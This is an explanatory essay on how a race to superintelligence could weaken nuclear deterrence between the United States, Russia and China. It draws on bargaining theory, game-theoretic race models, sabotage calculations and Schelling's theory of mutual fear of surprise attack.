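# How a race to superintelligence could destabilise nuclear deterrence between rival states

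## How nuclear deterrence works and what a race to superintelligence might change

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading another state from attacking by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if the other state believes its rival could retaliate even after a surprise attack. Strategists call this ability second-strike capability. When two rivals both have it, each can destroy the other even if the other strikes first, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. The United States and the Soviet Union reached this condition during the Cold War, and it still holds between the United States and Russia. China has been strengthening its ability to retaliate.

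Some researchers and officials expect AI to far outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and some of them expect the first country to build such AI to dominate the rest. If it could find hidden missiles, cut the links that carry launch orders or stop warheads in flight, the state that controlled it might be able to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. A government that expected a rival to gain this ability would have a reason to attack early, while its own weapons were still effective. No state has yet disarmed a nuclear power this way, so any assessment has to start from how deterrence works today.

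### Why retaliation counts for more than numbers

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence requires the ability "to strike back in spite of" an attack. He wrote the paper in 1958 for RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Weapons on an airfield are also targets, and a single old bomb from an old plane could destroy rows of the newest jets and missiles. A state can therefore have as many bombs as its enemy and still fail to deter an attack.

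A small piece of algebra shows how much hangs on this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper in game theory, considers a leader deciding whether to strike first. Let $V$ be the value of winning, $\pi$ the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, $D$ the damage from retaliation if it does not, and $I$ the cost of acting at all. The leader breaks even when the prize is worth

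$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

If we ignore $I$ and set the damage at 100, a strike with a one in ten chance of disarming the enemy makes sense only if the prize is worth at least 900. At even odds the prize must be worth 100, and at nine chances in ten only about 11. The number of warheads on either side matters only through its effect on $\pi$ and $D$. Since no leader can know $\pi$, the decision depends on the leader's estimate of it.

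North Korea is the standard example of a small nuclear arsenal that deters stronger states. The political scientist James Fearon discusses it in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before it had nuclear weapons, it would have been close to helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Its weapons now make invasion too dangerous to try, and the United States' far larger arsenal has not helped it persuade or frighten the Kim government into giving up its weapons programme. Fearon adds that North Korea must keep its weapons in such a way that some would probably survive an attack.

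Fearon compares war between great powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide, and the stronger party can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, or by limited nuclear use, and a side whose army is losing can still raise the bid because, as the strategist Thomas Schelling argued, nuclear weapons can devastate a population without first defeating the army that protects it. So the side with more at stake may prevail over the side with more tanks. For example, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global risks, that the American economy is some 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has little leverage over Moscow on matters that Moscow cares about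 enough. Fearon lists Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan among the stakes over which nuclear powers might bid too high.

### How states protect the power to retaliate

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and engineers design these boats to be quieter than the ocean around them. Nuclear submarines have collided underwater because neither crew detected the other. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that the United States has about 970 warheads on some 12 submarines, so a single boat that escaped an attack would carry roughly 80. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an official US review that called submarines the most survivable part of the American force.

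On land, Russia and China put some of their missiles on large trucks, which crews can move and hide under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. American politicians never accepted nuclear missiles on public roads, so the United States relies on silos. An enemy knows where the silos are, but there are many of them and thick concrete protects each one. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think-tank that argues for keeping the missiles, reckons that an attacker would have to use a nearly prohibitive share of its best weapons against them. Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground but hard to destroy once they have scattered or taken off. In 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian bombers, and Russia spread many of its aircraft over additional bases.

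These weapons are useless if nobody learns of the attack or if the order to fire never arrives. The United States and Russia treat an attack as real only after two independent methods detect it, in practice satellites that see the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles. China is building a similar system. The US Defense Department believes that China's satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. That would let China launch on warning, firing its missiles before the incoming warheads arrive. Under such a policy, leaders have minutes to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

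Leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons through nuclear command and control, a system of people, computers and communication links. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959) states the rule that this system must survive the attack it is meant to deter.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who spoke in the same interview as Winter-Levy, named three ways to break a rival's second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy the rival's whole arsenal in a disarming first strike, disable its command links so that surviving weapons cannot be launched, or build missile defences good enough to stop its retaliation.

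### The forces of the three main rivals

Nine states held about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, down from a peak of roughly 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The United States and Russia own about 86 per cent of them. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026.

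| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Of these, deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Submarines with nuclear missiles | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Missiles those submarines can carry | 280 | 208 | 72 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 60 | 20 |

"Deployed" warheads are mounted on missiles or kept at bases with operational forces. All the figures are estimates, and they have become harder to check since New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia exchanged data, expired in February 2026.

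China has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either of the other countries in the table, but many are new silos. Kristensen and Korda count 320 launchers in its three new silo fields, and the US Defense Department wrote in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into them. China also keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, separate from its missiles. This fits the strategy that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as "assured retaliation", in which a modest force has to survive an attack and then retaliate.

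China's nuclear force is growing, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) calls this projection feasible but dependent on many unknowns, such as how many silos China will fill. It also notes that a 1984 American intelligence study projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, whereas the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s. Even the highest recent projection, 1,500 by 2035, is less than half of today's American stockpile. With six submarines and few warheads on its launchers, China has the smallest margin of safety of the three countries, and probably the most reason to worry about a technology that finds hidden weapons.

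### Kinds of early attack and kinds of stability

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whether or not the rival plans to attack. It launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to strike. Bombing a data centre to keep a rival from finishing a powerful AI would be preventive. Firing missiles during a crisis, for fear that the rival's AI has just located them, would be pre-emptive.

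First-strike stability exists when neither side would gain enough by striking first to be tempted to do so in a crisis. It depends on details of hardware, such as how many warheads each missile carries. Russia's old SS-18 missile can carry up to ten, so an attacker could hope to destroy ten warheads with one or two of its own, and Russian commanders would have a motive to fire the missile before losing it. An American silo missile now carries only one warhead, so an attacker would have to use at least as many warheads as it destroyed, which is why the US review counted single-warhead missiles as stabilising.

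Arms race stability exists when neither side feels driven to enlarge or change its forces by what the other is building. Measures that strengthen first-strike stability can undermine it. For example, Russia, uneasy about American missile defences, has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Poseidon makes Russian retaliation more certain, but it also intensifies the arms competition. Fearon expects more such arms building if AI weakens second-strike forces, because states would restore their ability to retaliate, at some cost and with some danger along the way.

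### What the racers are supposed to be racing towards

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave a combined estimate of a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that forecasts have shortened quickly since then, that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it is already here.

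Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Fearon objects that "vastly exceeds" is more a placeholder than a definition. He argues that if we assume superintelligence could do anything physics permits, the possible threats are endless and nothing protects against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on it everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He prefers to ask what superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict a general's line of attack if the general chose it by tossing a coin in private.

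The prize in the race is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in 2014, as a level of advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race needs a finishing line and that this advantage is the only plausible one. If AGI brought wealth and better weapons but no such advantage, the winner could not dominate the losers, who might catch up in time, so losing would be far less frightening.

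### How a small lead could become a large one

One country could gain a decisive lead because AI can help to build better AI. Suppose one country is a year ahead of another, and both move at the same speed until the leader's systems can do AI research by themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of such a system, each working at 100 times the pace of a human researcher, and assume that together they speed up progress only tenfold. In the year that the follower needs to reach the same threshold, the leader would make ten years of progress at the old rate. If the resulting systems speed up research further, the process becomes what theorists call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues add that this feedback loop could include chip design and production as well as software, and they suggest that AI coding agents may already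 be its early stage.

The tenfold figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured it. The argument could also fail at several steps. Spies might steal the leader's methods and close the gap. Good ideas have to go through procurement and production before they become weapons, and an army then has to make thousands of further decisions, by Fearon's estimate, about how to use a new weapon before it is a working military capability. This last objection seems strongest for a fleet of undersea sensors or a missile shield. It is weaker for cyber attack, which needs no factory.

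Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of large lead that would matter differently to a nuclear-armed rival. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower others with, say, new drones or a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence would stay intact. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance itself, for example by making it impossible for submarines to hide, locating every mobile launcher, or providing a missile defence that stops retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter bids for such a monopoly by threatening sabotage.

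In the auction picture, a state facing subnuclear dominance can still bid by raising the risk of nuclear war, even though it would lose a contest of strength. A state facing a monopoly can't, because its rival can cancel its retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes a monopoly. It argues that waiting is safe in a nuclear standoff because a credible second strike deters both sides, but that a state gains no safety by waiting in an AGI race because the winner dominates in every domain. The conclusion follows if AGI really does cancel retaliation. Fearon thinks it is very unlikely to do so against well-arranged forces, and whether he is right is largely an engineering question. A state may also find it hard to tell which of the two conditions it faces, since a cyberweapon that could black out a country might reach its command links too.

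A race could unsettle deterrence in four ways, and only the first requires the technology to work. First, a state could lose its power to retaliate because of a disarming strike, severed command links or a missile shield. Second, it could wrongly fear that it had lost that power. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Third, a state could fear being overtaken and go to war while its arsenal still protected it, especially if its rival could not credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. Fourth, a state could be falsely confident of winning. Nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, tests of its abilities are imprecise, and a state may enter a confrontation without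 knowing that an enemy has penetrated its networks, so both sides may go to war expecting to win.

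## Bargaining theory: why a state that expects to be overtaken might attack first

Wars take lives and money even from the winners, so both sides would in principle do better to agree beforehand on the settlement a war is likely to bring. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments that understand this sometimes fight anyway. One reason he gave is that governments hide their weaknesses and bluff about their resolve, so both sides may expect to win. He also argued that war can start without secrets or mistakes. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to spare its rival later, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

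### Why a generous offer may not be enough

Because nobody can force a great power to keep its word, a rising state may sincerely offer good terms today but demand better ones once it is stronger, and its rival knows this in advance. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the rising state can keep the peace by making concessions along the way if power shifts slowly. But when the shift is large and fast, nothing the rising state can concede now makes up for what its rival expects to lose, and war can follow even if both governments know all the facts.

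*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this argument to a United States that reaches powerful AI well ahead of everyone else. A foreign government would have to judge how Washington would behave with powers no state has ever had. Good conduct today is weak evidence of future restraint, because an aggressive government would also behave well while it waited. Penalties that look heavy now might not deter anyone later. For example, a United States made enormously richer by AI could easily afford to forfeit a sum that seems huge today. Intentions can also change, because leaders leave office and those who stay may become more ambitious as their power grows.

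### A worked example: a decisive war

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever controls it. Each state values next year's benefits at 0.9 times this year's, so permanent control is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a decisive war now, but its rival is about to finish a powerful AI, which will cut that chance to 5% next year. The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative.

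If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of 10, minus the cost of the war, $d$. If it waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole disputed good, worth 1. Next year the rival will have to offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 5% of 10 minus the cost of war, or nothing at all if the cost is larger. War now is therefore the better choice if

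$$5 - d > 1 + 0.9 \times \max(0,\; 0.5 - d)$$

This holds whenever $d$ is below 4. The rival would gladly promise more for next year, since war would harm it too, but it would have no reason to keep the promise.

The result depends on how fast power shifts. If the declining state's chance of victory fell only to 45%, waiting could be worth as much as $1 + 0.9(4.5 - d)$, which is more than $5 - d$ whatever the cost of war, so the rival could prevent an attack by making concessions. A fall to 40% in a single year would make attacking better than waiting for any $d$ below 4, but the same fall spread evenly over two years would not. The possibility of an intelligence explosion matters so much to the argument because faster AI progress would leave the rival less time to compensate the declining state.

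The losses from a nuclear war are a reason not to attack. If they are 10 or more, the declining state should never start one, since even certain victory is worth only 10. For great powers, the losses would surely exceed the value of almost anything they dispute. But a leader might hope that the war would stay conventional. Suppose the losses from conventional fighting are 1 and nuclear escalation would add 100. The expected losses stay below 4 as long as the leader thinks the chance of escalation is under 3%. So nuclear weapons remove the temptation to attack only if leaders think escalation is likely enough.

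### A worked example: limited sabotage

A state that fears its rival's AI may not need to win a war. It could hack the computers that train the system, damage their power supply or bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call deterrence by the threat of such sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Whether sabotage is worth the risk depends on a simple comparison:

$$s \cdot a \cdot V > c + e \cdot N$$

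Here $a$ is the chance that the rival will gain dominance if nobody stops it, $s$ is the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and $V$ is the value of what the saboteur would save. The direct cost of the operation is $c$, the chance that it leads to nuclear war is $e$, and the loss from such a war is $N$.

A worried government might put $a$ at 0.3 and $s$ at 0.5, with the harm of being dominated at 1, the harm of nuclear war at 3 and the cost of the operation at 0.01. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the chance of nuclear war is below 4.7%. A more sceptical government might put $a$ at 0.05 and $s$ at 0.3, with the other values unchanged. Its limit is 0.17%, about 28 times lower, because the cost of the operation now offsets two-thirds of the expected benefit.

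The limits also depend on how bad leaders think domination would be compared with nuclear war.

| Highest chance of nuclear war at which sabotage pays | Worried government | Sceptical government |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war is as bad as domination | 14% | 0.5% |
| Nuclear war is three times as bad | 4.7% | 0.17% |
| Nuclear war is ten times as bad | 1.4% | 0.05% |

Patell and Guest suggest thinking about $a$ in terms of three claims a rival may doubt: that AI can bring dominance at all, that the United States is on track to get such AI, and that Washington would use it to threaten other states' survival. A government that gave each claim even odds would put $a$ at one in eight. The rival may also expect any American dominance to be temporary, which reduces $V$. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of whether China might attack, adds that the size of the gap in AI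 capability matters more than who crosses some threshold first. If Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would be unlikely to lose its place as a great power.

There are strong reasons to think $s$ is low. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Sabotage might also only delay the rival. If the rival could rebuild in a year, the saboteur would have saved much less than $V$ and would face the same choice again, against an angrier and better-protected opponent.

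### When racing is a choice

The examples so far take the rival's AI project as given. Several researchers have studied the race itself, usually by modelling it as a game between the United States and China. Their conclusions differ mostly because they assume different things about what happens if both sides hold back.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two beliefs that advocates of an American race to superintelligence need to hold. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which requires both a sudden leap in ability and a way to defeat nuclear retaliation. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The paper does not defend these beliefs, but argues that anyone who accepts them should also expect China or Russia to treat an American project as a threat to its existence, and perhaps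 to attack the project.

Such an attack would have to come before the project succeeded, because a decisive advantage from superintelligence would leave rivals unable to deter the United States. All-out nuclear war would threaten the attacker as much as the American project did, but an attack with cyber weapons or conventional missiles might look containable. Katzke and Futerman point out that these milder options could make an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect a milder response. In the inequality above, these options reduce $e$.

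They see three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and doubt all of them. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then Washington would have little reason to race them. The United States might keep its project secret, but huge data centres, visible power use and a large staff would make that hard. Or its rivals might think they could win, but only if the race were too close for anyone to slow down for safety. Espionage poses a similar dilemma. If a project leaks, rivals can copy it and keep up, but if it is secure against spies, they may turn to force, and concentrating the work at a few guarded sites would give them better targets.

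This argument works well against someone who wants to race because they believe superintelligence would be decisive. It is weaker against someone who wants a general lead in AI and doubts that any system could cancel nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state can pursue such a lead without racing to superintelligence.

They also argue that the race is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Suppose that a state racing alone gets 2, because it still risks war and loss of control, and that the state it leaves behind gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice for any state that believes the chance of its rival holding back is above one in nine, so verification would not have to be perfect.

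Mistrust could still keep the race going. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than loss of control, it will build its own, because 10% is the smaller risk.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, work out when restraint can last. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. The first is rewarded with $A$ and the second with $B$. A country that holds back while the other accelerates comes first with probability $x$, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost $c$, which here covers shared dangers such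 as uncontrolled AI, misuse and war between great powers. The race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does, if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

For example, suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and $x$ is one in four. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, which is worth a quarter of 8, or 2. If the shared danger reduces each country's payoff by less than 2, both countries race, though both would be better off if neither did. If it reduces payoffs by more than 2, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gains nothing by holding back. Deterrence affects $B$. If the losing country's nuclear weapons still protected it, second place might be worth 6, and a shared danger that reduced payoffs by more than 1 would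 make restraint stable.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly between restraint and racing until AGI arrives. If restraint brings better returns than racing in the meantime, cooperation is easier while arrival is unlikely, because a country that cheats can expect many rounds of retaliation. As arrival becomes more likely, the threat of later retaliation becomes a weaker deterrent. The commitment problem therefore returns when AGI is close, which is also when a broken promise would do the most damage.

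### When somebody is sure to go ahead

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a darker conclusion. Its players decide when to deploy AGI, and the longer they spend on safety research first, the more likely the AI is to work as intended. Let $\pi$ now be that probability, $V$ the value of AGI, $I$ the cost of deploying it and $D$ the damage to each state if it goes wrong. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

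$$\text{Leader} = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad \text{Follower} = -(1-\pi)D$$

The expected damage, $(1-\pi)D$, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever $V$ exceeds $I/\pi$, however severe the possible disaster.

Suppose $\pi$ is a half, $I$ is 1 and $D$ is 100. A state would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than 2, but it can expect an overall gain only if AGI is worth more than 102. At a value of 50, the leader expects to lose 26 and the follower 50, so both would race to lead despite expecting a loss. The paper calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A worse potential disaster (a larger $D$) widens this region because it raises only the upper threshold.

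A state that thinks its rival is careless has a further reason to hurry. If it believes its own AI has a 60% chance of working safely and its rival's has only a 50% chance, leading is worth an extra 10 to it, which is a tenth of $D$. This belief would also strengthen the case for sabotage.

The paper assumes that the race is under way and that one state will deploy, although neither would lose anything if neither deployed. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, let both countries choose caution, so a country that accelerates alone creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Increasing the danger can therefore stop the race in their model, but not in the first paper's. The first paper's bleaker result holds only for governments that no longer expect restraint from each other. It describes that situation well, but it is not evidence that Washington and Beijing are in it.

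Unlike the previous two models, those in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, let states attack through sabotage or pre-emptive strikes. In the simplest game between the United States and China, cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but sabotage is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Adding any of repeated play, pre-emptive strikes or "wonder weapons" from AGI research makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as uncontrolled AI.

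Sabotage can be the best choice in such a game only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the risk of escalation. Root's result depends on the payoffs he assigns to them, and nobody knows what those would be in a real race. Root agrees with Abraham and colleagues that a danger shared by both sides can make cooperation rational, but their models differ on repetition, which can support restraint in one and undermines stability in the other.

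### Whether the loser would still have a second strike

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the loser of the race has no second-strike capability, but the loser may be a state with hundreds of nuclear warheads.

Suppose the model also includes $R$, the damage that the losing state could still inflict if the leader used a working AI to dominate it. Only the leader would suffer this damage, so it does not cancel out, and a state would prefer to lead and dominate only if $V$ exceeded $R + I/\pi$. With $R$ at 100 and the other numbers as before, the threshold for $V$ rises from 2 to 102. In the paper, a financial penalty that only the leader has to pay has a similar effect.

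The leader might avoid retaliation by taking less and leaving the loser part of the prize, a case the paper covers. If the loser keeps 40%, the threshold rises from 2 to 10. If it keeps half, neither state has any reason to deploy first. Deterrence would therefore weaken the race but might not end it, because even a winner that cannot conquer its rival may gain a great deal.

Patell and Guest point out that a state could escape this threat only by reducing the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require solving several hard technical problems at once.

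Even if AI eventually made nuclear retaliation impossible, the state losing the race could threaten or attack the leader before then. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a related point about monitoring. If each side could reliably see that the other was years from AGI, both could take the time to be careful. But a state that saw its rival close to AGI might rush out an unsafe AI in self-defence. A nuclear-armed state might consider force instead, so reliable information would be calming early in the race but dangerous near the end.

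Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that whether deterrence survives matters more than who wins the race. If it survives, the winner will not rule the world. It might start more proxy wars and do much better in them, since nuclear powers usually neither use nor threaten nuclear weapons in such wars. If America lost the race, it could no longer police the globe, but it could still defend its own territory. In the terms of the first worked example, the declining state would then lose some of what it disputes with its rival but would still survive, and that loss is far too small to justify a nuclear war.

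Goldstein and Salib expect states to take desperate measures to restore deterrence if it does not survive. A government might let more officers launch nuclear weapons, in case drones killed the president. It might build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. A weak state might hide a stockpile of nuclear bombs in a remote place and threaten to set them all off. The threatened damage to the world's climate might deter an attacker whose missile defences could stop everything else. These measures would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. But the bargaining example leaves out this alternative to waiting or attacking, and a declining state that can protect its arsenal in time has less reason to start a war.

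### How likely a preventive attack is

Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about the likelihood of preventive war, with Hendrycks and colleagues near the high end and researchers at RAND near the low end. In the most systematic of the sceptical studies, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assume that progress towards AGI continues and examine how it would affect relations between states. After considering three scenarios, they conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. RAND's revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

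According to Clark (2025), in issue 430 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, the four main variables in the revised version are the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to the terms of the sabotage inequality. The fourth affects how much a state has to fear from a stronger rival. A government has little to lose by acting early if it expects its rival to make unbearable demands once ahead, but it can accept being second if it expects to be left alone.

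RAND judges the danger greatest if leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect the first mover's lead to last. They might then attack, provided they also thought that force would work and would not lead to general war. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states will have time to catch up and less reason to attack. Clark concludes that a leader who fully grasps how powerful AI might become could be more likely to start a war over it, which is an uncomfortable conclusion for people who advise governments.

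The leading state may be the more likely attacker, because a state that expects to lose its monopoly on AGI is, in bargaining terms, the declining state. It would also know that AGI was possible and what it could do, and it could use AGI in the attack. A trailing state, by contrast, would have to start a war with a strong opponent over a technology that did not yet exist. Goldstein and Salib likewise suggest that a country with AGI might be tempted to attack before its rivals got it too. However, the United States had a nuclear monopoly until the Soviet bomb test of 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. The leader in AGI would also face the same deterrent as any other state if its rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

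Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a trailing state would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss the danger as science fiction. Cyber attacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres might do more, but the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what Rendall and colleagues call "ostensibly harmless activity". A data centre that trains a dangerous AI may look just like one that runs a popular chatbot.

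They then give reasons to worry anyway. States that feared a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars in the past, and the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders' disbelief might also fade quickly if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They would then have little time to check what they were seeing, and their estimate of $a$ in the inequality above could jump from 0.05 to 0.3 within weeks.

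On balance the sceptics seem right about a deliberate attack in peacetime. The attacking government would have to believe in a technology nobody had yet built, know where to strike, expect the strike to work and trust a nuclear-armed rival not to escalate. These conditions might be easier to meet in a crisis that had begun over something else. Rendall and colleagues point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute. If the two fought there, a government would be deciding what to destroy in an existing conflict rather than choosing between an attack and peace, and its rival's AI would be one more reason not to back down.

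## Crisis theory: mutual fear of a first strike and confidence of victory

If the United States and China fought over Taiwan, each would have to judge whether the other was about to use nuclear weapons. The commitment problem concerns a rival that will be stronger in a few years, but in a crisis a government may attack because it expects to be hit within hours, or refuse to back down because it expects to win. Beliefs about AI could strengthen both motives, even if AI could do much less than governments believed.

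### Striking out of fear

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents who both prefer peace could still go to war because each feared that the other would attack out of fear. The version in Schelling (1980), a later edition of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and knows that the other may be thinking the same.

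A small model shows when fear is enough. Suppose a state expects to lose $L_1$ if it strikes first, $L_2$ if its rival strikes first, and nothing if neither does. Let $q$ be the chance it gives to the rival striking. If it strikes, it loses $L_1$ for certain. If it waits, it loses $qL_2$ on average. Striking therefore looks better when

$$q > \frac{L_1}{L_2}$$

Between two states with secure second-strike forces, striking first reduces a state's losses very little. Suppose $L_1$ is 95 and $L_2$ is 100. A government would then have to be more than 95% sure of an attack before striking made sense. If it attacked a rival that would have held back, it would lose 95 that it could have avoided, whereas if it waited by mistake, it would lose only 5 more than if it had attacked. Schelling put his own condition in these terms, comparing the loss from a mistaken attack with the loss from mistakenly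 holding back.

Now suppose its leaders come to believe that AI can locate most of the rival's missiles and submarines, so that a first strike would leave the rival little to retaliate with. If $L_1$ falls to 20, the threshold falls to 20%. A mistaken attack would still be a catastrophe, but mistakenly waiting would be four times as bad.

Leaders only have to believe that AI makes a disarming strike possible, and some serious people already do. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, writes that AI, combined with space sensors, drones and hacked phones, makes it possible to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. With the same weapons on both sides, a government that believed Bracken would have a lower threshold for striking first than one that shared Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes.

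The threshold can also fall for a state that has no advanced AI. If its rival might be able to disarm it, the state could lose its independence as well as its cities if it is struck first. If $L_2$ rises from 100 to 190 while $L_1$ stays at 95, the state would strike if it were more than 50% sure of an attack.

### How one side's fear raises the other's

A lower threshold also changes what the rival has to fear. Suppose each government sees a 10% chance that the other will strike for reasons other than fear, such as a hidden plan or an unauthorised launch. If both thresholds are 95%, neither government needs to worry that the other will strike out of fear, because each would do so only if it were almost certain that an attack was coming. So $q$ stays at about 10%.

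If both thresholds are 20% and each side knows it, that reassurance is gone. Say each government thinks there is a 15% chance that the other is already frightened enough to strike. Its estimate becomes

$$q = 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.15 = 0.235$$

This is above 20%, so both would strike, although neither wanted a war and the original 10% had not changed.

The example depends on neither side knowing how frightened the other is. Schelling showed that fear does not grow gradually between calculating opponents who know the basic risks. In his illustration, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0, so attacking becomes the better choice once the chance that the other side will attack passes a threshold of 50%. If each side has a known 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both choose to hold back. If one side's chance is 80%,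 the other attacks to protect itself, and the first sees this coming and attacks too. The danger either stays at its original level or becomes a certainty. In an AI race, a modest change in the perceived advantage of striking first could therefore push two states past the threshold without an intermediate stage in which anyone noticed the danger growing.

Schelling described several ways for fear to grow step by step. One is nervousness, as when a householder's trembling hand alarms a burglar. Another can arise when a government decides by vote, because more of its members favour attack as the danger seems to rise. He gave most attention to warning systems, which can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber. For a given system, officers can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A frightened government will tell them to react on less evidence, which makes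 an attack by mistake more likely and gives its rival good reason to do the same.

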